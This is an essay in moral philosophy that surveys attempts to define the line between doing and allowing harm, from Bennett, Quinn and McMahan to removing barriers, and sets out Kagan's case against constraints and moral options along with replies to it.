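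This is a reasonable response to the framing experiments, but it supports some of the evidence for the doctrine better than the rest. Poisoning someone and failing to treat a stranger's illness are standard cases, but a trolley on a looped track and a man who has to decide whether to light his neighbour's furnace are not. If Colombo is right, we should be less confident about our reactions to non-standard cases, including the reactions that philosophers use to choose between rival accounts of doing and allowing.

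## Where the line between doing and allowing falls

Philosophers test definitions of doing and allowing harm mostly on unusual cases, because only those can separate one definition from another. Every serious definition classes a poisoner as doing harm and someone who ignores a stranger's illness as allowing it. Colombo, however, thinks we should be less confident about the unusual cases. The definition matters because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics such as Kagan and Jonathan Bennett argued that no account of the distinction could both match our ordinary judgements and be morally relevant.

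### Causing the harm

The simplest proposal is that a person who does harm causes it, while a person who allows harm only fails to prevent it. This would explain why the distinction matters, since people are arguably responsible only for what they cause.

But neglect causes things too. If the only person who can water some houseplants leaves them dry and they die, she is responsible for their death, and it is natural to say that her neglect caused it. The main theories of causation imply this too. On one of them, roughly, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, and these plants would have lived if she had watered them. Bennett (1980) makes a similar point in *Morality and Consequences* about a door that slams because he does not grab it.

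The word "cause" may have a narrower sense that excludes neglect. Bronner (2018), in *Two Ways to Kill a Patient*, argues that we can understand both killing and causing death in two ways. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that in the narrower sense a person causes an outcome only if he does it rather than merely allowing it. This sense may help with a medical rule against causing patients' deaths, because a doctor who lets a patient die would not break the rule. But it can't explain what doing harm is, because it already relies on that notion.

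### Imagining the agent away

Another approach is to ask what would have happened without the agent. If a swimmer drowns a man by holding his head under water, the man would have lived if the swimmer had never existed. If the man is already drowning and a bystander ignores him, he would have died even if the bystander had never existed.

Kagan examines a version of this test that depends on whether the victim would have been better off if the agent had never existed. One of his counterexamples is a king who saves his queen from choking and stabs her in the thigh at the same time. She is better off than she would have been without him, but he has still stabbed her. Woollard replies that we should ask about the particular harm, here the thigh wound, rather than the victim's overall welfare.

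That repair doesn't help with Kagan's other example about a royal family. A prince wastes his inheritance and can no longer afford to eat. His elder brother, who is now king, won't feed him, and he dies of hunger. If the elder brother had never existed, the younger would have inherited the throne and eaten well. So the test implies that the king killed his brother, when he clearly only let him die.

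Perhaps an agent merely allows a harm if it would still have happened had the agent been somewhere else at the time. Frances Howard-Snyder's counterexample is Franz, an SS officer who tortures someone to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time, so the test wrongly implies that Franz merely allowed the death.

To draw the line, Alan Donagan proposed in 1977 that we imagine the agent not intervening in the course of nature, perhaps because he is asleep or in a trance. Bennett objects with a case in which Henry feels a muscular spasm coming on that will jerk his hand onto an alarm button, and suppresses it with difficulty. The alarm would have gone off if Henry had been unconscious, so on Donagan's test he keeps it silent. Bennett thinks he merely refrains from setting it off. This case is less convincing than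 that of the two brothers, because suppressing a spasm takes effort, and someone could reasonably say that Henry was keeping the alarm quiet.

Kagan finally considers a test on which an agent does harm if the harm would not have occurred if he had reacted differently. Suppose someone watches Maude drown. If he had not refused to save her, she would have lived, so he counts as doing harm. The same is true of every ordinary case of allowing harm, so the test removes the distinction between doing and allowing.

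These tests attracted defenders of the doctrine partly because they seem to explain why allowing harm is less serious. If a death would have happened without you, it may seem that you are no more responsible for it than if you had never existed. Bennett calls this a muddle, because the bystander, unlike someone who never existed, could have prevented the death and chose not to.

### Counting possible movements

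Bennett wanted a distinction that did not depend on earlier moral judgements. He noticed that whether we say someone "killed" a houseplant by not watering it depends largely on whether watering it was her job. So instead of trying to define "killing" and "letting die", he asked whether a harm came about because of something a person did or something she did not do, and tried to define that difference by the ways she could have moved her body.

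He illustrates this with three stories in which a vehicle rolls down a slope and over a cliff. In the first, John pushes the vehicle to start it rolling. In the second, it is already rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and John kicks the rock away. In the third, John could put a rock in its path but does not.

In the story in which John kicks the rock away, Bennett thinks we can divide everything John could have done with his body at that moment into equally specific kinds of movement, because we have objective measures of space and time. A few dozen of these would dislodge the rock. For each of them there is a similar movement, such as the same kick in a slightly different direction, that would leave the rock where it is. John could also have moved in a great many ways that are nothing like kicking a rock.

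Suppose John could move in 1,000 ways, 30 of which would dislodge the rock and lead to the crash. If he moves in one of those 30 ways, his conduct is *positively* relevant to the crash, because most of the other ways he could have moved would have avoided it. Now suppose instead that he fails to put a rock in the vehicle's path, and that only 30 of the 1,000 ways he could have moved would have saved the vehicle. His conduct is then *negatively* relevant, because most of the ways he could have moved would still have led to the crash.

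Bennett thinks this difference is "obviously without moral significance". If someone is to blame for a disaster, it is no excuse that most of the other things he could have done would have led to the same disaster.

He then argues that killing is no worse than letting die, leaving aside cases that people describe either way, such as unplugging a respirator. Letting a person die involves being negatively relevant to the death, along with further features, such as knowing about the danger, that can only make the conduct worse. Killing involves being positively relevant to the death, with no other agent or series of coincidences in between. But hiring a murderer is no better than committing the murder, and whether a falling rock reaches its victim by coincidence makes no moral difference in itself. So if positive relevance is no worse than negative relevance, killing is no worse than letting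 die.

Bennett can still explain why people believe otherwise. An instruction to do something restricts a person to a small range of movements, all of which may be painful or expensive, whereas an instruction not to do something usually leaves nearly everything else open. He compares being banished *to* Liechtenstein with being banished *from* it. Avoiding a killing is therefore usually easier than preventing a death, and we may be mistaking this difference in difficulty for a difference between killing and letting die.

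He also tests this with a pair of cases. A village in southern Africa is about to lose its water, and a well would cost 10% of Bennett's income until he retires. In one version, he doesn't give the money. In the other, he is about to lose 10% of his income but can recover it by suing for a trust fund that would otherwise pay for the well. He expects people to judge both versions alike, however large the sacrifice or the benefit.

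Many people will probably agree that there is no moral difference between Bennett's two versions, but the pair may not contain a case of doing harm. Bennett stipulates that his lawsuit would succeed, which suggests that he has a good claim to the money. A defender of the doctrine could agree that the versions don't differ morally, and say that in both Bennett only keeps his own money from helping the village.

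### Keeping still and shooting first

Bennett's account has trouble with cases in which someone keeps still. In one, which the encyclopedia takes from Quinn, dust will settle and close an electric circuit if Henry stays completely still, setting off an explosion that will kill Bill. Any movement by Henry will prevent this. In another, a motion detector will set off the explosion if Henry moves at all.

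On Bennett's account, Henry is positively relevant to Bill's death if he stays still and lets the dust settle, because every other option would have saved Bill. If he waves an arm and sets off the detector, he is merely negatively relevant. These classifications seem to be the wrong way round. Quinn adds that Henry may stay still if he must to save five other people, but may not wave his arm for the same purpose.

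Bennett had already discussed a version of the dust case in 1980. He accepted that Henry "lets" the dust fall, but said this only shows how his own distinction differs from the one between doing and letting. He also denied that staying still is always negative, because saying that Henry stayed still tells us exactly what his body did, while saying that he moved rules out only one possibility among many.

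In his later reply, Bennett describes a man who does seem to do harm by staying still. The man finds himself sitting on a woman's chest. Almost any movement would let her breathe, but he stays still and she suffocates. Bennett suggests that we usually treat stillness as allowing because it is hard to set up a situation in which stillness is almost the only way to bring something about. He also suggests that we are sensitive to both Donagan's distinction and his own. If Henry had to sweat and strain against spasms to stay still while the dust settled, his stillness would count as active on both tests, and Bennett expects that we would then see it as doing.

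The woman's case refutes the slogan that you can't do anything by doing nothing, but it doesn't support Bennett's explanation. For both the man on her chest and Henry in the dusty room, the only fatal option is to stay still, yet we react to them differently. The obvious reason, which counting movements leaves out, is that the man's weight stops the woman breathing, whereas Henry's body does nothing to Bill.

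Howard-Snyder's other objection is harder to answer. An assassin, Sassan, is about to shoot Victor. A second assassin, Baxter, is watching and will shoot Victor if Sassan hesitates. Sassan could save Victor by shooting Baxter, but he shoots Victor instead. Nearly everything else Sassan could have done would also have led to Victor's death, so on Bennett's account he is only negatively relevant to it, even though he shot and killed Victor.

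Bennett replies that we should ask about Victor's death *at that moment*. If Sassan had hesitated, Victor would have died slightly later, so most of Sassan's options would have avoided a death at that time. Howard-Snyder responds by moving Baxter closer to Victor or giving him a faster gun, so that Victor would die at the same moment either way. If we ask instead about Victor's death from this particular bullet, she can give Baxter a switch that fires Sassan's gun. If we ask whether Victor was killed *by Sassan*, we assume the answer the account was supposed to provide.

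*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* finds a mistake that Bennett's account shares with the earlier tests. They all assume that a person does harm only if they make the difference to whether it occurs. Suppose Baxter, behind a bulletproof shield, will shoot Victor if Sassan doesn't. Sassan can't save Victor, but he still kills him if he fires first.

The case also damages Bennett's argument that killing is no worse than letting die. Sassan kills Victor while being only negatively relevant to his death, so something other than the number of alternative movements makes this a killing. Bennett's list of the features that separate killing from positive relevance doesn't include this factor, and until we know what it is, we can't rule out that it matters morally.

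### The most direct contribution

On Quinn's account, whether an agent does or allows harm depends on his most direct contribution to it. He does harm if that contribution is an action and allows it if it is a failure to act. A contribution is less direct than another if it helps to explain the harm only by explaining the other. In Foot's Rescue I, for example, the rescuers act when they drive on to save the five. But their driving explains the other man's death only by explaining why they didn't help him, so their most direct contribution is the failure to help.

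Quinn's account handles Sassan's case easily, because Sassan contributed to Victor's death by pulling a trigger, whatever Baxter would have done. However, Quinn doesn't explain the difference between actions and inactions that he relies on. Bennett pointed out that we can apply the account only if we already know which ways of behaving count as actions. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* asks, for example, why pushing a boulder onto someone shouldn't count as not leaving the boulder where it is. It suggests filling this gap by applying the earlier tests to the agent's conduct instead of to the harm. If Sassan had never existed, he would not have pulled the trigger, so pulling it is an action. But it would still have been true that he did not shoot Baxter, so not shooting Baxter is an inaction.

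Quinn thought that people can do harm without acting. Suppose you are on a train, on your way to save some drowning people, and you see someone tied to the track ahead. You could stop the train, but you let it run him over because you want to reach the others. Quinn thinks you kill him, because you want the train to keep going for your own purpose, and so what it does counts as your doing. In his view, you would not have killed him if you had some other reason for not stopping the train and would not have minded someone else stopping it.

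This exception matters to anyone who wants to exempt inaction from needing justification, since the passenger does harm without moving. But suppose another passenger stays in her seat only because she is giving first aid and can't reach the brake without stopping. She is just as inactive as the first passenger, and the man on the track dies in the same way. Oddly, whether each passenger killed him then depends on what she wants the train to do. An account of doing harm was supposed to answer that question without relying on what the agent intends.

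### Removing a barrier

The hardest cases for all these accounts are those in which someone removes a barrier to harm. Such cases are not rare. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that in many guns, pulling the trigger fires the bullet essentially by removing a barrier. The encyclopedia discusses four examples of this kind.

- A man has given his accountant power of attorney. He learns that the accountant has misunderstood him and is about to sign away 10% of his income to save lives in a poor village. He phones to stop the payment.
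- A doctor has just put a patient on a respirator, and the patient will die without it. Five more patients arrive who need it to survive. The doctor unplugs the first patient to save them.
- A man leaps from a burning building. A firefighter puts a self-standing net below him and goes to help elsewhere. The man's enemy pulls the net away, and he dies.
- An innocent man is standing on a gallows with a noose round his neck. Someone pulls a lever, the trapdoor opens, and he hangs.

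In all four cases, someone's action removes what was keeping another person alive. Yet the phone call and the reassigned respirator look like allowing harm, while pulling away the net and opening the trapdoor look like killing.

Quinn and Bennett classify all removals of barriers as doing harm. Quinn thought that his account might need "special amendments" for some of them, but never said what these were. Bennett thought the phone call was plainly no worse than failing to send the village money in the first place, and took this as evidence that his distinction doesn't matter morally. He also suspected that this argument was too easy, because a critic can say that the man simply doesn't give his money away in either case. Bennett agreed that this was a natural way to see it, but he could find no way of drawing the line like that without relying on moral judgements, so he kept his distinction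 based on bodily movements.

*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* (2005) defends the related view that you let something happen only if it would also have happened had you made no decision about it. Withdrawing aid fails this test, so a doctor who disconnects a patient causes the death, although the disease is normally what kills the patient. The paper compares this with walking out of a warm shelter into a blizzard, where you cause your own exposure to the cold. If you instead stayed inside and stopped feeding the fire, you would be letting yourself die.

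This way of drawing the line is clear and doesn't depend on any moral judgement, but it suits critics of the doctrine better than its defenders. The paper rejects the view that killing is harder to justify than letting die, so it can say that unplugging causes death without treating it as especially hard to justify. A defender who counted the phone call as doing harm would have to explain why it needs no more justification than not sending the money.

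Samuel Rickless takes the opposite view and classifies every removal of a safety net as allowing harm, as people usually take Foot to do. He argues that the enemy's malice distorts our reaction. If a firefighter moves the net to save five other people, she only lets the first man die, and Rickless thinks the same is true of a passer-by who moves it for the same reason. He treats the gallows differently because the man there was not already falling or ill, so whoever pulls the lever starts the sequence that kills him.

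The explanation of the gallows is plausible, but malice can't explain all of our reactions to the net. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* removes the malice by supposing that a private citizen needs a net to save his wife, Violet, from another burning building. In one version he takes back his own net, and in the other he takes a net that belongs to the man who has jumped. Taking his own net seems permissible and taking the other man's does not, although he wants to save Violet in both versions.

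### Who provided the barrier

Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) that removing a barrier to harm sometimes does harm and sometimes merely allows it. The person who removes the barrier merely allows harm if he provided it himself and it either needs more from him to sustain it or has not yet started to work. Otherwise he does harm.

| Case | Did the remover provide it? | Self-sustaining? | Already working? | Result |
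|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man stops his accountant's payment | Yes | No | No | Allowing |
| The doctor reassigns the respirator | Yes | No | Yes | Allowing |
| The firefighter moves her own net | Yes | Yes | No | Allowing |
| The enemy pulls the net away | No | Yes | No | Doing |
| The owner of the gallows opens the trapdoor | Yes | Arguably not | Yes | Arguably allowing |

The rule rests on the idea that someone who withdraws aid he is still providing is in much the same position as someone who never began to help. Once the aid no longer depends on him, the victim is safe, and taking it away creates a new danger. McMahan also allows one person to withdraw aid on behalf of another. A second firefighter may move the net for the first, and a doctor acting with official sanction may switch off a machine that a colleague switched on, but an enemy who sneaks into the hospital and switches it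 off kills the patient.

The gallows are an obvious problem for this rule. If the person who opens the trapdoor owns it, holding the victim up takes continued use of that person's property, so the trapdoor may not count as self-sustaining. The rule would then imply that a hangman who owns his gallows lets people die. McMahan could borrow Rickless's answer that the victim was in no danger until the trapdoor opened, but whether the victim was already in danger isn't one of McMahan's three factors.

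*McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* describes another awkward case. A machine supplies a dying patient with a drug, and his body has adapted to it so thoroughly that if the doctors switch off the machine, he will die of shock rather than of his illness. Switching it off is surely killing him, even though the doctors provided the drug and the machine is still supplying it. In his 1993 article, McMahan also required that the provider not have caused the victim's need for the aid. That requirement may exclude this case, but he later gave it up.

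The same paper's main objection is to the term "self-sustaining". A respirator may run without anyone touching it, but McMahan says that it isn't self-sustaining if it uses resources that "properly belong to the Provider". The paper argues that this brings a moral judgement about what the provider may do with those resources into a definition that McMahan wanted to be morally neutral. If we call a withdrawal "letting die" because the provider has a right to withdraw, we can't then use that label to explain why he may do so.

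His view has strange results in the case of fish. He accepts that a man who has bred fish lets them die when he removes them from his aquarium. In the paper's example, a fish from the sea has slipped in among them. When the owner empties the tank, he apparently kills that fish but lets all the others die.

The charge of circularity is only partly right, because owning something doesn't always make it permissible to take it away. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* describes a case in which the owner of a net pulls it from under a falling man because the heat might damage its expensive frame. Many people would call this murder, even though the net belongs to the person who removes it. So McMahan's rule can count a withdrawal as allowing harm without implying that it is permissible. Still, anyone who uses ownership to draw the line has to explain why it should affect whether a person does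 harm or merely allows it. Woollard accepts this task and makes ownership part of her analysis.

The case of the owner who protects his net also shows that the difference between action and inaction may matter separately from the difference between doing and allowing. An owner who leaves his net folded up beside him while a man falls doesn't seem to commit murder, but one who pulls it from under the man to save the frame does. On McMahan's rule, both owners merely allow the death. According to the survey, the two distinctions are separate, and people hesitate to call the removal "allowing" because it is an action. If that is right, an action that only allows harm may still be harder to justify than doing nothing.

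### A third category

Some philosophers conclude that removing a barrier is neither doing nor merely allowing harm. They disagree about how serious it is.

Matthew Hanser calls such cases preventing people from being saved. He thinks this is morally equivalent to allowing harm, other things being equal, but worse if the resources the victim needs don't belong to the agent. His verdicts are therefore close to McMahan's, but he doesn't have to say that the enemy with the net does harm in the same way as a poisoner.

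Timothy Hall describes these cases as denials of resources. How bad they are depends largely on who has a right to the resource, whereas how bad a poisoning is doesn't depend in the same way on who owns the poison. He also argues that the ban on ordinary harming comes from personal rights that people have before any political arrangements, and that the rules about denying resources do not. This explains why the phone call and the stolen net seem so different without claiming that the call is really like a failure to act and the theft like a push.

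Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland call removing a barrier "enabling" harm. The agent's action is relevant to the harm, but no complete causal process connects the two. They place enabling between doing and allowing, so on their view a person must sacrifice more to avoid enabling harm than to avoid allowing it, and still more to avoid doing it.

A single intermediate position doesn't fit the four examples well. The phone call seems no harder to justify than keeping one's money, while opening the trapdoor seems as hard to justify as any killing. If pulling a trigger removes a barrier, as in Schaffer's gun example, and removing a barrier is always less serious than doing harm, then many shootings are less serious than stabbings. Any account that treats barrier removal more leniently needs a reason to exclude shootings. Hanser and Hall can at least point out that a shooting doesn't take away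 a resource the victim was relying on.

Philosophers still disagree about which barriers count. Elselijn Kingma and Woollard ask in a paper whether a pregnant woman can do harm to her fetus. In comments on that paper, included in the University at Buffalo's *Interdisciplinary Activities* (2026), Phil Reed and David Hershenov object to comparing such cases with an ordinary push, because the victim of a push is independent of the pusher, whereas a fetus depends on the woman for aid. Their objection returns to Foot's difficulty about whether a dependent being is already in danger.

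McMahan hoped that a better definition would answer the objection that the distinction fails to match common intuitions, but he did not think it would make the doctrine secure. He suggested that those intuitions might then seem less well grounded than we would like. In a passage included in a page of quotations titled *doing and allowing*, he imagines someone who must either kill one person to save two or let the two die. If she refuses to kill, one more person dies than if she had killed, and McMahan asks whether how she acts on a single occasion could matter more than everything good in that person's life. This doubt remains however we classify nets and respirators, because wherever the line falls, the doctrine sometimes requires people to let two die rather than kill one.

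## Kagan's case against a constraint on doing harm

McMahan's doubt concerned a person who lets two people die because she refuses to kill one. In *The limits of morality*, Kagan (1989) argues that nobody has found a good justification for her refusal. He also attacks the belief that there are limits to the sacrifices we must make for others. The two attacks are connected, because he thinks anyone who keeps those limits but gives up the ban on doing harm will end up permitting murder for profit.

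### The extremist, the moderate and the minimalist

Kagan presents his argument as a dispute between three figures. The extremist thinks we must always do what is best overall, whatever we must sacrifice. Kagan concedes that few people believe this and nobody lives by it, but he spends most of the book defending it. The moderate stands for ordinary morality and accepts both constraints and options. She thinks we may not kill one person to save several, and that we need not give up everything we have to help strangers. The minimalist thinks morality requires even less, so that a person may do almost anything. An egoist, who thinks we need only look after ourselves, would be one example.

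Kagan uses the minimalist mainly as a threat to the moderate, so he doesn't define the position closely. In his earlier article on the demands of consequentialism, he described ordinary morality as "precariously perched between two extremes". Many arguments against the extremist would also free us from duties the moderate wants to keep. For example, David Heyd suggested that morality demands only what is needed to preserve society. But the moderate thinks we must at least save a stranger's life when we can do so without any sacrifice, and society would survive if nobody ever did.

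A very demanding morality can still contain constraints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* gives the example of W. D. Ross, who believed in separate duties not to kill, lie or break promises, and thought that we must do the most good we can whenever this breaks none of them. An argument against options therefore does not refute constraints, and Kagan has to argue against them separately.

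Later writers have used Kagan's labels more loosely. In *Against Moderate Morality*, Berkey (2012) uses "extremist" for anyone who thinks morality demands significantly more than common sense allows, including Peter Singer. Berkey suspects that these philosophers have not taken the moderate's convictions seriously enough, so he argues from requirements of justice that moderates already accept.

### A reason the moderate already accepts

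Kagan, too, starts from something the moderate believes, which is that you must save a drowning child if doing so would only wet your trousers. The moderate also thinks that you may refuse at some point as the sacrifice grows, up to the loss of your legs or your life. But the child has as much to lose as before, so it would be odd if your reason for saving her vanished once the sacrifice passed a certain size. Kagan thinks it more plausible that the reason remains, and that a large enough sacrifice stops it from settling what you must do. He takes the reason to be that saving her does good, and concludes that the moderate accepts a pro tanto reason to promote the good.

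The moderate's belief that dying to save others is admirable supports this, since it would be hard to explain if there were no reason to make the sacrifice.

If Kagan is right, the moderate can't hold that inaction needs no justification. Anyone who leaves the child in the water needs a reason to weigh against the reason to save her, even if nobody is entitled to demand an explanation. The moderate can't avoid this conclusion as the minimalist can, by denying that there is any general reason to do good.

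The moderate must also explain why it is wrong to drive over one man to save five in Foot's Rescue II, even though the reason to promote the good favours doing so. And she must explain why the same reason doesn't require a rich person to give away money that would save lives. Kagan doesn't accept an appeal to intuition alone as an answer. In the earlier article he dismissed that approach as "mere intuition mongering" and asked for the reasons behind the intuitions.

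The weakest step in the argument is the move from a reason to save the child to a general reason to promote the good. The encyclopedia describes a case where you come across a drowning child on your way to make an urgent donation that will save two lives. If the duty to save her were just part of a general duty to do good, you should walk past. Many people think you must stop, which suggests that emergencies involve a separate and stronger duty. The moderate could therefore explain why you must get your trousers wet to save a child without appealing to a general reason to promote the good. But she would still need to explain why it is good to make the donation on an ordinary day, and the obvious explanation is that it saves two people. The case shows that promoting the good is not our only reason to help, but that is not enough for the moderate to escape Kagan's argument.

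### Three demands on a constraint

The third chapter of *The Limits of Morality* is about doing harm. Its argument runs roughly as follows.

1. There is always a reason to do what would be best overall, and sometimes the best thing overall would be to kill someone.
2. A constraint against killing therefore needs some feature of the act that defeats this reason. The moderate's natural candidate is that killing does harm, while refusing to kill merely allows it.
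3. To rely on this feature, the moderate must be able to draw a line between doing and allowing harm.
4. The line must match her verdicts on particular cases.
5. The line must also have a rationale, which explains why the difference matters and why it forbids doing harm even to prevent more harm.
6. No account of the distinction meets all three demands.
7. So the moderate has not justified a constraint on doing harm.

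Kagan thinks the moderate does best to understand doing harm as interfering, or breaking into the course of events to someone's disadvantage. But the tests he tries, which imagine the agent away, are the ones that failed in cases like that of the starving prince. (He adds that a ban on doing harm might forbid nearly everything we do.)

The line between doing and allowing harm is hard to repair without losing its rationale. Those tests were appealing partly because an agent who merely allows harm was thought to leave the victim no worse off than if the agent had never existed. If we adjust a test until it fits every case, it may no longer have any connection to that idea. Bennett's account has the opposite problem, since he drew a fairly exact line but gave it no moral importance.

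Kagan also considers whether doing harm might be special because the relation between a killer and a victim is terrible. But suppose that two murderers will each kill an innocent person unless you kill a third innocent person. If you refuse, two people will stand in that relation to their victims, and if you kill, only one will. So the terribleness of the relation seems to be a reason to kill.

Another suggestion is that whoever has a person's life in their hands should treat it as that person's interests require. If you don't interfere, a healthy man's life is in his own hands, and shooting him takes it out of them. A drowning man's life is already in the hands of the bystander. But Kagan points out that, in a sense, everyone's life is in other people's hands, since we all depend on others not to shoot us. To explain why this dependence differs from the drowning man's, the moderate would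 have to assume that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters, which is what she was trying to show. And in the case of the two murderers, killing the third person would again reduce the number of lives that somebody mistreats.

Both suggestions fail for the same reason. Philosophers call a reason *agent-neutral* if everyone has it, such as a reason to want fewer murders, and *agent-relative* if it applies only to people who are related to something in the right way, such as your reason not to commit a murder yourself. A constraint has to be agent-relative, because it forbids you to kill even when your killing would mean fewer killings overall. But explaining why killing is bad seems to give everyone a reason to reduce the number of killings. Kagan lists three mysteries the moderate has to solve: what the distinction is, why it matters, and why it leads to this kind of ban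 rather than to a goal that everyone shares.

The third mystery would remain even if someone found a perfect definition of doing harm, but it threatens only part of what the moderate believes. Suppose a death by killing is ten times as bad as a death by drowning, and no one has more reason than anyone else to prevent either. On this purely agent-neutral view, it would be wrong to kill one person to save five from drowning, which matches Foot's verdict and the common one on Rescue II. But it would be right to kill one person to stop two murders, which the moderate rejects.

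In his next chapter, Kagan argues similarly against the view that what is forbidden is *intending* harm. A moderate who replaces the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing with the Doctrine of Double Effect still has to explain why she should not intend one death to prevent other people from intending two.

### The harm-benefit asymmetry

In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) accept Kagan's argument that even if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, as the moderate claims, this is not enough to forbid killing one person to save five. The doctrine compares killing the man on the road with letting five people drown. But the rescuers who drive on, killing him, also benefit the five, so we need to know how a reason to benefit people compares with a reason not to harm them.

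Invented numbers can illustrate the gap. Suppose the reason against killing a person has a strength of 10, and the reason against letting a person die has a strength of 1. Stopping the jeep lets five people die, so the reasons against it total 5. Driving on kills one person, so the reason against it is 10, and the rescuers should stop. But if the reason to save a life is as strong as the reason against taking one, saving five lives adds 50 in favour of driving on, and the rescuers should run the man over.

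Kagan concludes that the moderate must also claim that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons to confer benefits of the same size. MacAskill and Mogensen call this the Harm Benefit Asymmetry. It compares two kinds of action, making someone worse off and making someone better off.

A defender of the doctrine could not avoid the asymmetry by saying that what we do matters more than what we allow, whether it is good or bad. If doing added as much weight to benefits as to harms, the rescuers' reason to save the five would grow along with their reason not to kill the one.

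MacAskill and Mogensen also give an independent reason to reject the idea. In their example, you have the only vial of a drug and can use it to save one person. Somebody else could use it to save five people in a place you are not allowed to enter. If the difference between saving people yourself and letting others save them mattered as much as the difference between killing and letting die, you would have to keep the vial and save the one. They think you clearly ought to let the five be saved. Even someone who agreed with Anscombe that you may save the one would hardly think you must. So doing harm seems to have a special weight that doing good lacks.

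It is less clear that the asymmetry is an extra premise in rescue cases. The rescuers benefit the five by keeping them from drowning, so the reason to save them may be the same as the reason against letting them drown, in which case the numbers above count it twice. If we count it once, a strong enough version of the doctrine by itself forbids driving on. The moderate would still need the asymmetry for benefits that don't rescue anyone, as when injuring one person would make several comfortable people richer. Kagan will ask her for its rationale whether she treats it as a separate claim or as part of the doctrine.

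### The squeeze on options

Moderates usually defend options by arguing that we would otherwise have to sacrifice too much. On this view, you may leave a stranger to die if saving him would ruin you. Kagan objects that if avoiding such a sacrifice can justify not preventing a death, it might equally justify causing one.

He developed this objection against Scheffler, who accepted options but rejected constraints. Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests extra weight. In Kagan's reconstruction, you may count your own gains and losses at up to *M* times their real size. You may then do something that is not best overall as long as

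loss to others ≤ *M* × gain to you.

Most people think you need not pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. Suppose that $10,000 is worth 1 unit to you and that the stranger's life is worth 1,000 units to him. You may keep your money only if *M* is at least 1,000. Now suppose you could inherit $10,000 by killing your rich uncle. His loss is 1,000 and your gain is 1, so with the same *M* you may kill him. A smaller *M* would forbid killing your uncle, but it would also require you to pay to save the stranger. The formula can't distinguish the two cases because it depends only on how much each person gains or loses, not on who causes the loss.

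Scheffler might reply that giving up an inheritance is not a sacrifice, because the money was never yours. That reply doesn't apply to Trammell's case about the thief, where the $1,000 is already yours and shooting the stranger still seems much worse than refusing to pay for a rescue.

Options without constraints can even permit more than consequentialism does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you may save your own life instead of giving it up to save two others. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, you would also be allowed to kill two people to save yourself, which no consequentialist would accept if the three deaths were equally bad. So the moderate can't simply keep her options if she gives up her constraint on doing harm, because her view would then move towards the minimalist's.

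Adding a constraint on doing harm rules out murdering the uncle, but Kagan can still ask why what you would lose counts against the duty to save people and not against the duty not to kill them. The encyclopedia distinguishes three answers.

Some philosophers think that costs to you never help to justify breaking a negative duty. On this view, no cost to you could help to justify harming the uncle, but the view doesn't answer Kagan's question.

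Others think that what you would lose by obeying a negative duty can count against it, at least for some of these duties. Suppose someone has thrown a fat man off a cliff, and he will crush you unless you vaporise him with a ray gun. Many people think you may save yourself even though he has done nothing wrong, though a third party might have no right to take your side. These philosophers usually add that you may not throw an innocent person in front of a trolley to save your own life. They have to explain why your life counts against the duty not to kill the falling man but not against the duty not to kill the person you would throw.

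The remaining answer is that costs count against every duty, but negative duties are much stronger. Losing your legs might then excuse you from saving a life without entitling you to take one. In the encyclopedia's example, you may normally kill an innocent person only to save at least 100 others, and your permission to save your own life is as strong as a duty to save ten people. You could then never kill just to save yourself, but if you were one of those in danger, saving 90 people might be enough.

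This last answer is the moderate's best, because it treats the agent's own losses the same way whether the agent does harm or allows it. It also shows that the moderate needs only a big enough difference between the reason against doing harm and the reason against allowing it, not an absolute ban on killing. But Kagan says she has failed to justify that difference, so her options depend on finding a successful account of why doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

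Kagan also considers whether the moderate could base options on rights instead of costs. She might say that you are free to keep your money because you have a right to keep it. Kagan replies that there are two kinds of right. A thin right only forbids others to take the money from you, while a full right also makes it permissible for you to keep it. The moderate is entitled to assume a thin right if she has already established a constraint against stealing, but a full right includes the option she wants to prove. Kagan had made a similar point against Heyd, that it may be wrong for society to force a sacrifice on you even if you are morally required to make it.

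### Slote's reply and the problem of heroes

In 1991, Philosophy and Phenomenological Research published a symposium on the book, in which Kagan replied to Kamm, Michael Slote and a third critic, whose paper was called "Defending moral options". One dispute was about how an option can leave both choices open.

The difficulty appears in Kagan's earlier criticism of Thomas Nagel, who thought that personal projects give people reasons that others don't share. If your own reasons outweigh the reason to help others, we can see why you may refuse to help, but it is hard to see why you may make the sacrifice, since you would be acting against the stronger reason. Heyd tried to avoid this by saying that the two kinds of reason can't be compared. That permits both choices, but it does so even when helping requires almost no sacrifice, and the moderate thinks we must help then.

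In *Shelly Kagan's The Limits of Morality*, Slote (1991) separated what you have most reason to do from what morality permits. The encyclopedia illustrates this view with a choice between giving ten units of good to someone else and giving nine to yourself. Your personal reason is stronger, so all things considered you ought to take the nine. But you are always *morally* permitted to do what your moral reasons favour, so giving away the ten is morally permissible too.

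Kagan replied that this makes generosity irrational. If the balance of your reasons favours taking the nine, a person who gives away the ten acts against reason. Few people who believe in options want to say that heroes act against reason, or that everyone who declines to be a hero does what reason requires.

This is a good objection to Slote, but the moderate has a simpler reply. She can say that a cost to you gives you a permission to avoid it, which can be stronger or weaker, rather than a reason that *requires* you to avoid it. If your permission to keep one unit for yourself is strong enough to outweigh a duty to give others ten, you may keep it, but you may also give the ten, because nothing requires you to use a permission. This makes options coherent, but it doesn't explain why costs should create such permissions. It also doesn't solve the problem of the rich uncle, because a permission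 based only on cost would allow you to kill him too.

### Whether failure so far is enough

Kagan's case against the distinction rests largely on the failure of particular proposals, mainly ones about how things would have gone without the agent. Other approaches have appeared since, including McMahan's rule about barriers and Woollard's account, which offers both a line between doing and allowing and a rationale for it. According to the reading list for the University of Oxford's *Philosophy 128* (2024), Kai Draper argues that people's rights explain the usual verdicts better than the doctrine does. If Draper is right, the moderate may not need the line that Kagan asks for. She would still have to explain why you may not violate one person's right in order to prevent two similar violations.

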